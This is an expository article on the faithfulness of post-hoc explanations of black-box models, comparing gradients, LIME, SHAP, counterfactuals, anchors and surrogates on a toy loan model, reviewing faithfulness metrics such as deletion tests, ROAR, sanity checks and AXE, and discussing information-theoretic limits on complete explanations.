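# Faithfulness and manipulability of post-hoc explanations of black-box models

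## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what would make it faithful?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's output that a separate procedure produces after the model is trained. The model is a function f that takes an input x, such as a loan application, and returns an output f(x), such as a credit score. A training algorithm fits f to past data, and the result may contain millions of numbers whose joint effect no person can follow. Post-hoc methods leave f unchanged and produce a simpler description of its behavior, such as a list of the features that most affected the output, or a change to the application that would have reversed the decision.

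Some of the demand for such accounts comes from the law. A lender in the United States that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that both the regulation and its purpose require those reasons to reflect the real basis of the decision. Developers also use explanations to find faults. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. Their explanations revealed a fault that the accuracy figure had not, because they traced the classifier's predictions to words like "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, almost always in those about atheism.

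### Readable models and black boxes

Some models need no post-hoc explanation because a person can read them. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) lists decision trees, if-then rules and linear models as forms that researchers generally accept as readable, though a very deep tree can also be hard to read. A black box is a model that people cannot read, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that a readable list of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts about as well.

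Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against accepting the label "inherently interpretable" without verifying it. For example, researchers had treated attention weights, which control how strongly a language network draws on each word, as a direct view of the network's reasoning, but later experiments cast doubt on that interpretation.

Explanations can also be global, covering the model's behaviour on all inputs, or local, covering one decision. Most of the methods below are local, on the assumption that a function too complex to describe as a whole may still be simple for inputs close to one applicant's. A feature may matter a lot overall but be irrelevant to a particular case, or the reverse.

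### One refused loan

A very small model makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose a bank records two yes/no features of each applicant: A is 1 if the applicant has a high income, and B is 1 if the applicant lives in a postcode that the bank favours. The model multiplies them:

f(A, B) = A × B

A score of 1 means approval and 0 means refusal, so the bank approves only applicants who have both a high income and the right postcode. The bank owes an explanation to an applicant with a high income and the wrong postcode (A = 1, B = 0), whose score is 0. The example uses a model anyone can read so that readers can check each explanation against what the model does.

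Feature attributions give every feature a number for its contribution to the output. The plainest is the gradient, the list of slopes of f at the input. For the loan model the slope in A is B and the slope in B is A, so at this applicant the gradient is (0, 1). A slight rise in B would lift the score one for one; a slight change in A would do nothing, because B = 0 multiplies it away. (The calculation treats the features as if they could take values between 0 and 1, which no real applicant has.)

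Gradients have a blind spot, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed with a function that rises until x reaches 1 and is flat from there on. Moving from x = 0 to x = 2 takes the output from 0 to 1, yet the slope at x = 2 is zero, and the gradient credits x with nothing. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the input x:

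IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions then sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. For images, they suggest an all-black picture as the baseline. If the baseline for the loan is an approved applicant (A = 1, B = 1), income receives 0 and postcode receives −1, so postcode accounts for the whole fall from 1 to 0. A different baseline can give different attributions.

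LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the atheism classifier, fits a simple model g to the black box around one input. It generates variations z of the input, asks the black box for its output on each, and looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where the weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks with the distance D from the explained input, σ sets how fast it shrinks, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Usually g is a linear formula with few terms. Take the four possible applicants as the variations, and let σ be such that an applicant who differs in one feature has weight 1/2 and one who differs in both has weight 1/4. The best linear fit is then A/3 + 2B/3 − 2/9. Around this applicant, LIME makes postcode twice as important as income.

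SHAP comes from cooperative game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the team. Write v(S) for the average output when the features in the set S keep the applicant's values and the remaining features vary as they do in some reference data. With n features, the score of feature i is

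φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets that leave out i. The factorials amount to averaging over every order in which one could fix the features. Let the reference data be the four possible applicants, all equally likely. With nothing fixed, the average score is 1/4, since one applicant in four has both features. Fixing income at 1 raises the average to 1/2. Fixing postcode at 0 makes it 0, whatever the income. The two orders give:

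| Order of fixing | Change due to income | Change due to postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then postcode | 1/2 − 1/4 = +1/4 | 0 − 1/2 = −1/2 |
| Postcode, then income | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 1/4 = −1/4 |
| Average | +1/8 | −3/8 |

The scores sum to −1/4, which is the applicant's score of 0 minus the average of 1/4. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that, for a given treatment of missing features, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy and two further conditions: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. To handle missing features, one can average over people who resemble the applicant in the fixed features, or ignore correlations between features and average over everyone. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the first method but often approximate it with the second. In the loan example,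 income and postcode are independent, so both methods give the same scores.

A counterfactual explanation gives no scores. It is a changed input that would have received a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, offer the example of a person with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. To find such a case they search for an input x′ that minimises

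λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the wanted output and d the distance from the original, and they raise λ until the output is close enough to y′. Their distance adds up the changes in each feature, divided by how much that feature normally varies, which favours changing few features. For the refused applicant the answer is "change postcode". Income does not appear in it, although the approval would depend on income as well. Wachter and colleagues are clear about this limit, and their own experiment illustrates it. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance test and race. The counterfactuals changed the race of Black students and left the race of white students alone, so a white student would have seen no sign that race played any part.

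Anchors, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, are rules that hold a decision in place: as long as the rule applies, the other features hardly matter. The precision of a rule R is the share of inputs satisfying R that get the same output as x,

precision(R) = P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies R )

and its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy R. The method searches for the rule with the widest coverage among those whose precision is very probably above a threshold, for instance 95 per cent. "Postcode not favoured" is an anchor for the refusal, with precision 1 and coverage 1/2. "High income" is none, since half of the high earners get the loan. On real data from the lender Lending Club, one anchor for a prediction of a bad loan was a credit score of 649 or lower.

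The last method, the surrogate, is global. A surrogate is a simple model, often a short decision tree or a few rules, that a developer trains to imitate the black box and shows in its place. One surrogate for the bank's model is "approve if income is high".

All the local methods identify the postcode as a factor, but they give different values for income, which gets 0 from the gradient, 1/3 from LIME and +1/8 from SHAP. The values differ because the methods make different comparisons, not because any of them is miscalculated. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to this applicant, LIME measures the average trend among similar applicants, and SHAP compares this applicant with the average one. A number from any of these methods is hard to interpret without knowing which comparison it is based on.

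### The same outputs, or the same steps

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the model. Shanklin and colleagues take this to mean accuracy about the model's behaviour for a particular input, while Jacovi and Goldberg require accuracy about the reasoning process behind the prediction. The two definitions are alike for many purposes, but the distinction matters when different computations produce the same outputs.

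The bank might run either of two programs, both of which return A × B for every applicant. Program P reads the income first, refuses the applicant if the income is low, and otherwise reads the postcode. Program Q reads the postcode first, refuses the applicant if the postcode is not a favoured one, and otherwise reads the income. For the refused applicant, P reads both features and Q reads only the postcode. "The program did not use this applicant's income" is therefore true of Q and false of P, and no test that compares only inputs and outputs can show which program the bank is running.

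Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, name the two standards. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it yields the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness if its steps match too, meaning that on the same data its intermediate results should be close to the values the network computes at each layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes from the algorithm it uses and the hardware that runs the algorithm. In Marr's terms, P and Q compute the same thing by different algorithms.

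Most post-hoc methods aim to explain a model's behaviour. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) describes them as producing explanations that correlate with what the model does around a given data point. Sundararajan and colleagues require attributions to be identical for any two networks with equal outputs on all inputs, an axiom they call implementation invariance, and they fault rival methods for breaking it. An explanation that obeys this axiom cannot distinguish P from Q. P and Q are also a counterexample to a related premise that Jacovi and Goldberg found underlying much of the literature, namely that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

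The right standard depends on what the reader needs the explanation for. An applicant who wonders whether moving house would help only needs to know how the model's output would change. The test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) fits that need, because it says a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's output on related inputs. A regulator who wants to know whether the bank considered the applicant's income at all needs to know the steps the model took to reach its output.

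A surrogate whose outputs match the model's can still mislead if they match only for the people in the data. Rudin considers a recidivism model that uses age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a surrogate that predicts arrest from race could imitate the model fairly well, but it would be false about what the model computes. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model containing race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Unlike confusing P with Q, this error can be detected from behaviour, because changing only the race in a person's record changes the surrogate's output but not the model's.

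A faithful explanation describes the model, and even when the model is accurate, the explanation can be a poor guide to the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, discuss this problem for scientists who explain a predictive model in the hope of learning how nature works. A model can predict outcomes correctly through a process that differs from nature's, and describing the model better does not remove that difference. Learning that the bank's model relies on postcodes, for example, does not show whether, or why, people in those postcodes repay their loans. An explanation can also be perfectly faithful but useless if it merely repeats the model's output, an example that Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) mention in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*.

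### Fidelity and plausibility

Two other properties often pass for faithfulness. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which a surrogate gives the same output as the model. Guidotti and colleagues compute it like ordinary accuracy, with the black box's outputs standing in for the correct answers. Here are two surrogates for the loan model:

| Income | Postcode | Loan model | "Approve if income is high" | "Refuse everyone" |
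|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | not favoured | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| low | favoured | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| high | not favoured | refuse | approve | refuse |
| high | favoured | approve | approve | refuse |

Each rule agrees with the model on three applicants out of four. The income rule leaves out the postcode, and the one applicant it gets wrong is the person who asked for an explanation. "Refuse everyone" uses neither feature and has the same fidelity of 75 per cent. Higher fidelity would not show that a rule is faithful, because fidelity depends on who applies. If only 2 per cent of applicants combined a high income with an unfavoured postcode, the income rule would reach 98 per cent and still leave out the postcode. Rudin objects to high averages on similar grounds, because an explanation that is right 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, who usually has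 no way of knowing.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. "Approve if income is high" is plausible because it sounds like ordinary banking. Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case. They imagine a judge who reads a risk score with its explanation and believes that the explanation shows how the score was produced. Text generators trained on human-written explanations are likely to produce explanations of this kind, because the training rewards resemblance to human reasons and does not ensure a match with the model's own. Heat maps can be misleading in the same way. Rudin shows one that marks the parts of a photograph supporting the label "Siberian husky". It looks sensible, but the map for "transverse flute" on the same photograph is nearly identical.

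An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose at hand, rather than simply whether it is faithful. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They do not think people can determine how faithful a method is by judging its explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation.

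## How can faithfulness be measured when the right explanation is unknown?

People cannot tell from reading an explanation of a black box whether it is faithful, so researchers use automated tests. Most alter the input features that the explanation identifies as important and record how the model's output changes.

### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test, the tester removes features in order of attributed importance, highest first, and records the model's output after each step. If the highest-ranked features are the ones that matter, the output should fall quickly, and the area above the output curve is the score. An insertion test starts from a blank input and restores the features in the same order, so the output should rise quickly if the explanation is good.

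Some explanations name a set of features R without ranking them. Two scores are common for these. Let s(x) be the model's score for the decision it made. In the notation of Shanklin and colleagues,

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

Comprehensiveness measures whether R was necessary for the decision, and higher values are better. Sufficiency measures whether R alone was enough, and lower values are better, despite the name.

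For the applicant with a high income and an unfavoured postcode, we define s as 1 if the bank's model refuses and 0 if it approves. We remove a feature by replacing it with an approved applicant's value for that feature, which is 1.

| Explanation names | Decision without it | Comprehensiveness | Decision with only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| postcode | approve | 1 | refuse | 0 |
| income | refuse | 0 | approve | 1 |

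Both scores favour the postcode explanation. But if the tester removes features by setting them to 0, as one blacks out a pixel, every altered application is refused. Both explanations then get 0 on both scores, so the test cannot distinguish them.

A decision with more than one cause creates a different difficulty. For an applicant with a low income and an unfavoured postcode, the postcode alone is enough for a refusal, so its sufficiency is perfect. Its comprehensiveness is 0, because the low income would have led to a refusal anyway. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, proved a similar result for models that classify graphs, meaning sets of points joined by edges. They define

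Suf(R) = exp(−p), Nec(R) = 1 − exp(−q)

where p is the chance that the label changes when the tester alters everything outside R, and q is the chance that it changes when the tester alters R itself. Faithfulness is the harmonic mean of the two, which is 0 if either is 0. Now take a classifier that answers yes whenever a graph contains an edge. One edge is a complete reason for the answer, but if the graph has several edges, removing that one changes nothing. Necessity is 0, and so is faithfulness. To score above 0 an explanation would have to list every edge.

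When an explanation gives numbers, the tester can check those as well. Faithfulness correlation removes random groups of features and correlates the drop in output with the sum of the attributions in each group. Infidelity treats the attributions φ as a prediction of how the output will respond to a change I in the input, and averages the squared error:

infidelity = E[ (φ · I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))² ]

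Suppose we apply this measure to the approval score f for the first applicant, changing the postcode from 0 to 1. The gradient (0, 1) predicts the rise in f exactly, so its error is 0. The SHAP scores (+1/8, −3/8) give an error of about 1.9. They are still correct, because they describe the difference between this applicant and the average one, whereas this use of infidelity treats them as slopes.

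### Retraining after removal

A more general weakness of deletion is that the output may change because the altered picture is strange, and not because the missing pixels mattered. A photograph with most of its pixels painted over is an off-distribution input, unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their classifier was right on 76.68 per cent of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. After they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. A new network that they trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels still held most of the useful information, so most of the original drop came from the strangeness of the pictures.

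Their method, remove and retrain (ROAR), therefore trains a new network after removing pixels. It ranks the pixels in every training and test image by importance, replaces the highest-ranked ones with the average colour, trains from scratch on the altered images and records the accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy means a better explanation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels, removing between 10 and 90 per cent of each image. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network) did no better than a random ranking and often did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared attributions over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the attributions across such copies, did far better.

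Hooker and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They generated 16 features, only 4 of which carried information, and ranked them in exactly the wrong order. When they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until all 12 useless features had been removed, which correctly showed that the ranking was bad. Accuracy fell early when they did not retrain, so the worst possible ranking looked informative.

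But this test measures the accuracy of a retrained network, while the explanation describes the original one, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the bank's data included each applicant's nearest branch, which reveals the postcode, and the model used only the postcode. A model retrained without the postcode would learn to use the branch instead and lose no accuracy, so a correct explanation would get a poor score. Hooker and colleagues remove features in several stages partly for this reason, since accuracy should drop sharply once every feature that carries the information has been removed.

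The score can also improve when an explanation loses information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, proved this with an example where the input is two coin flips and the label is the result of the first. A faithful explanation identifies the flip the model uses. If the model uses the second flip, removing it leaves the first, which still determines the label, so the faithful explanation scores badly. An explanation that always picks the first flip, regardless of which one the model uses, gets the best possible score.

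They then looked for the same effect in real image classifiers. Blurring a heat map cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score on ROAD, a later variant that removes pixels differently, in 78 of 81. The likely cause is the shape of the removed area. On a set of bird photographs, deleting a random half of the pixels left an accuracy of 71 per cent after retraining, while deleting one random rectangle of the same area left 28 per cent. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove scattered pixels, so those two methods may owe part of their lead to the shape of their maps.

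### Scrambling the model

Another test changes the model instead of the input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if scrambling a network's weights leaves a heat map unchanged, the map cannot depend on what the network learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the maps before and after. They also shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

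When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's layers, the maps from plain gradients changed a great deal, and so did those from GradCAM, a method that works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same map however many layers they randomised, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using a trained model. With integrated gradients, the shape of a bird stayed visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, so someone judging by eye could have taken the map of a randomised network for a sensible explanation. But when they took the sign of each attribution into account, the correlation with the original map vanished almost immediately.

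These results depend partly on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check on images that combined several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed, and its maps highlighted that object.

The check is also easy to pass. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random picture would pass, since new weights would produce a new picture. The check can rule out a method for tasks such as debugging, but it cannot rank the methods that pass.

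### Models with a known answer

Testers can check an explanation against the truth when they already understand the model. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, used this idea to test fidelity metrics. They trained decision trees on two sets of 52,000 synthetic images containing circles, squares and crosses. For each prediction, they listed the pixels the tree had used and gave this list to four popular metrics as a perfect explanation. The scores from all four metrics indicated a lack of fidelity, and the best was 30 per cent away from the value a perfect explanation should get.

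Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that the metrics are not reliable enough for real use. That may be too harsh. We can see which pixels a tree used, but not how much credit each pixel deserves. They assigned credit using impurity, a quantity from the tree's training, and a metric that compares attributions with changes in output could reasonably give those attributions a low score.

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tested metrics without assuming they had a perfect explanation. They took explanations from SHAP, LIME and two methods that draw a curve of each feature's average effect, then damaged them by known amounts. They did this either by adding noise or by shuffling each curve, so that the effects kept their sizes but belonged to the wrong feature values. On 13 real datasets, they counted how often each metric gave the intact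 explanation a better score than the damaged one, which guessing would do half the time.

| Metric | Intact beats noisy | Intact beats shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| Rebuilding the model's output | 0.962 | 0.995 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.959 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.887 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.361 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | 0.333 | 0.283 |

(The noise in the middle column is as large as the typical variation of the curve itself.)

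Rebuilding is Selbæk and Hammer's own metric. It adds up the effects that an explanation reports for each feature and measures how well the sum predicts the model's output on new data. Intact SHAP explanations reproduced 80 per cent of the variance in the output, while shuffled ones did worse than always predicting the average. Infidelity usually scored the shuffled version higher, because it mostly tests the sizes of the attributions and shuffling preserves those. Max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Sparseness and complexity measure how far an explanation concentrates on a few features. Noise tends to increase that concentration, so both metrics usually gave better scores to the damaged version. Neither is meant to measure faithfulness, but test suites often report them next to metrics that are.

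Random damage is an easy case, though. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) tested metrics on explanations that were deliberately wrong. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions but may reach them differently. The researchers started with models that decided by a single protected feature, favouring men in German credit data and white people in two criminal-justice datasets. From these they made ten variants that gave nearly the same predictions for real people but behaved differently on artificial inputs, which led LIME or SHAP to name a harmless "foil" feature instead. Because they had built the models, they knew that the protected feature was the correct explanation. They then wrote explanations by hand that each named one feature as important, and checked whether a metric gave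 the correct one a higher average score than the foils.

They compared three metrics. PGI, the prediction gap on important features, is the average change in output when the tester perturbs the features that the explanation ranks highest. PGU is the same quantity for the features ranked lowest, so there a small gap is good. Rawal and colleagues' own metric, AXE, uses no artificial inputs. For each person x in the data, it works as follows:

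1. Take the n features that the explanation for x ranks highest.
2. Ignore every other feature and find the k people most similar to x.
3. Predict the model's output for x from its outputs for those people.

The AXE score is the share of people for whom the prediction matches the model's actual output. For the high earner with the unfavoured postcode, an explanation naming the postcode makes everyone in an unfavoured postcode a neighbour. The bank refuses all of them, so the prediction is right. An explanation naming income makes all high earners neighbours. Half of them get the loan, so the prediction is no better than chance.

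AXE ranked the correct explanation above the foils for all ten models, with scores from 0.955 to 1.000 for the protected feature and from 0.680 to 0.765 for the foils. PGI failed on three models and PGU on seven. On the credit model built to fool LIME, PGI scored the correct explanation at 0.032 and the foil at 0.148. The count of three slightly understates PGI's failures because it compares the correct explanation only with the foils. On one COMPAS model counted as a success, the correct explanation scored 0.006, while explanations naming an unrelated feature averaged 0.075. PGI can be fooled in the same way as LIME and SHAP because it also depends on the model's behaviour on artificial inputs.

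AXE has its own weakness, which this experiment did not test. It measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, and a feature can do that even if the model never uses it. If the nearest branch reveals the postcode, an explanation naming the branch would score as well as one naming the postcode. PGI would detect this error, since changing only the branch doesn't change the output. AXE also uses only the model's outputs on the dataset, so it cannot distinguish between the bank's programs P and Q. Rawal and colleagues want explanations to reflect differences in internal mechanism, but their metric can detect such a difference only if it changes at least one prediction.

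### Agreement between metrics

How much the choice of metric matters in practice depends on how often the metrics agree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Tomsett and colleagues that several popular faithfulness metrics correlate only weakly, so the method ranked highest by one is often ranked lowest by another. More recent results are mixed. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) ran 13 explanation methods on four models that classify documents and extract information from them, using eight datasets. The rankings from deletion curves, sufficiency and faithfulness correlation agreed strongly. Sensitivity-N, another test that removes random groups of features, had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with these three. Infidelity and monotonicity, which checks whether the output moves steadily in one direction as features change in order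 of importance, correlated with none of the others, because infidelity gave nearly every method the same score and monotonicity, an all-or-nothing score, was usually 0. Selbæk and Hammer found moderate agreement when they ranked four explanation methods for the same model, with correlations of 0.45 between rebuilding and faithfulness correlation and 0.43 between rebuilding and infidelity.

Strong agreement is less reassuring when the metrics share a procedure. In Saifullah and colleagues' study, the most faithful method overall was occlusion, which covers part of the input and records the change in output. Occlusion is itself nearly a deletion test, and the metrics used the same replacement values as the explanations. Rawal and colleagues point out that a tester can choose perturbations that make PGI reproduce LIME or SHAP exactly, which gives the chosen method a perfect score.

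Metrics can disagree without any of them being broken. Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Suppose a lender's score is 0.9 if the file contains a payslip or a bank statement, plus 0.1 for a landline, and an applicant has all three. The payslip alone gives 0.9, but removing it doesn't change the score because the bank statement remains. The landline alone gives only 0.1, but removing it lowers the score by 0.1. Sufficiency therefore ranks the payslip first, while comprehensiveness ranks the landline first.

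Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the metrics test different claims. A list of reasons can fairly be read to mean either that the listed features were enough for the decision or that the decision depended on them. A good score supports one of these claims, for one choice of replacement values. High comprehensiveness shows that replacing the listed features with those values changes the output, but not that the features would have been enough by themselves.

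The purpose of an explanation can help decide which claim to test. The official interpretation of the American rule on credit refusals, which Shanklin and colleagues discuss, forbids lenders to omit any principal reason for a refusal. A sufficiency score would not detect such an omission. For the applicant with a low income and an unfavoured postcode, a notice that named only the postcode would score perfectly, but if the applicant moved house because of it, the bank would refuse the loan again because of the low income.

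## Can a short explanation describe a complex model completely?

A notice that omits a reason for refusal can lead an applicant to try the wrong remedy, so one might ask for a complete explanation, which would let the reader work out the model's output for every possible input. For most conceivable models, such an explanation cannot be short, because there are far more possible models than short explanations.

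### Counting descriptions

Suppose the bank records 20 yes/no features instead of two. There are then 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different kinds of applicant, and a model must approve or refuse each kind, so there are 2 to the power 1,048,576 possible models. A computer stores a written explanation as a string of bits, and fewer than 2ⁿ strings are shorter than n bits. If each explanation describes at most one model, fewer than one model in a thousand has a complete description more than ten bits shorter than 1,048,576 bits. At 7 bits per character, a description of that length has about 150,000 characters and takes more than two hours to read. Each further feature doubles the length, so 30 features require about 150 million characters. A more concise language would not help, because it only changes which models have short descriptions.

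The bank does not pick its model at random, though. "Approve if income is high and the postcode is favoured" remains a complete description however many other features the bank records. What matters is the Kolmogorov complexity of the particular model f, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. (Switching to another programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount.)

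Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function g that stands in for the model f. If g has lower complexity than f, the two must differ on at least one input. If they agreed everywhere, the short program for g would also compute f, so f would be no more complex than g. But the theorem guarantees only one differing input, and a single wrong answer among a million may do no harm.

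### The four-way theorem

A language model assigns probabilities to long texts rather than returning a yes or a no, so a complete explanation has to convey those probabilities. Suzuki and Wang (2026) proved in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that four conditions cannot all hold for such a model: the task is complex, the model performs well, the explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful.

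Suzuki and Wang measure performance by perplexity. If the model gives probability Q(y|x) to the right answer y for input x, its perplexity is 1/Q(y|x). The base-2 logarithm of the perplexity is the log-loss in bits, so a model that gives the right answer a probability of 1/8 has a log-loss of 3 bits. The complexity of the task is C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x. An explanation e of the model's behaviour on x is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the model's probability for every possible answer to any desired precision. Interpretability is harder to define, so they use only a necessary condition for it, that the explanation must not be too long.

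With |e| for the number of characters in the explanation and L for the largest number of bits that a character takes, the theorem is

−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

where c is a constant that does not depend on the model, the input or the answer. The same inequality holds for averages over many inputs and answers. The proof builds a program that prints the right answer:

1. Use the explanation to calculate the model's probabilities for all answers.
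2. Give every answer a codeword, with shorter codewords for more probable answers. A standard coding method needs at most about −log Q(y|x) + 4 bits for the answer y.
3. Join a fixed decoding program, the explanation and the codeword for y. Together they print y when given x.

The joined program cannot be shorter than C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that outputs y given x. The second logarithm in the inequality accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends, and c accounts for the decoder and other fixed parts.

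Suppose the right answer takes 10,000 bits to specify and the model's log-loss on it is 1,000 bits. The model then contributes 9,000 bits of knowledge that the question does not contain. A completely faithful explanation must let a reader recover the model's probabilities, so it needs roughly 9,000 bits as well, ignoring the constant. At 7 bits per character, the densest possible writing, this would take about 1,300 characters. Ordinary English carries far less information per character, so a prose explanation would be several times longer. An explanation of the model's behaviour on all questions, rather than just this one, must be at least as long as the longest explanation for a single question, up to a constant.

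The bound must use the complexity of the answers rather than their entropy, which measures how unpredictable they are on average. Any model's average log-loss is at least the entropy, so a bound based on entropy would hold for explanations of any length. Suzuki and Wang give the example of a task whose only answer is a long string with no pattern. The answer's entropy is zero, but its complexity can be arbitrarily large. A model that always returns the string has a log-loss of zero, and a completely faithful explanation of it must contain the whole string. Most readers would be content with "it always returns the same stored text", so complete faithfulness requires much more than people usually want to know.

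### How far the theorem reaches

A language model's code and weights are a completely faithful explanation of it. Suzuki and Wang compare the size of this explanation with what a person can take in. A small model with 7 billion weights of 8 bits each comes to 56 billion bits. Someone who read English at a normal speed, day and night, would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so the weights would take 14 years. The record for reciting pi is 70,000 digits, or 233,000 bits. A long text can still be easy to grasp if it has a pattern, like "01" repeated a million times, but then a short program can replace it. The theorem rules out such a replacement because it sets a minimum length for every completely faithful text. It also covers explanations of a network's inner workings, because one can count the internal values as part of the output.

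For a single yes/no decision, however, the inequality places no meaningful limit on an explanation. A program that prints "refuse" is tiny, so the right-hand side is close to zero whatever the model. Under Suzuki and Wang's definition, the word "refuse" is a completely faithful explanation of one refusal because it fixes the probability of both outcomes, but the applicant learns nothing new from it. The theorem limits explanations of the bank's model only if one treats the whole table of decisions as a single long output, which leads back to the counting argument.

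Nobody can compute the complexity term C(y|x) in general, or put a number on the bound for a real language model. If a short program could answer questions and write text as well as a large model does, C(y|x) would be small and the conflict would disappear. Suzuki and Wang think this is unlikely because programs wrote text poorly until large language models arrived. That reason is plausible, but it is a historical observation and not part of the proof.

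A short description can determine a model completely without helping anyone understand it. For example, the rules of chess, the training code and the random seed can completely determine a chess network that learned only by playing against itself, and they take up far less space than the network's weights. With enough computing time, anyone could use them to reproduce every move without learning why the program chooses one move over another. Suzuki and Wang leave limits on computing time to future work.

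They conclude that regulators should assume explanations of AI systems are always incomplete, and that researchers should explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. The first conclusion is reasonable for systems that write text or draw pictures, if the complexity hypothesis is right. The theorem doesn't help researchers choose which parts to explain, because it covers only complete faithfulness and not explanations that are slightly wrong, or wrong only in cases nobody cares about.

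### How much error a short explanation must have

Rao's framework allows explanations to have some error. For a model f, ε(k) is the smallest error possible for an explanation of at most k bits. This error never rises as k grows, and it reaches zero when k equals the complexity of f. How quickly it falls depends on the model.

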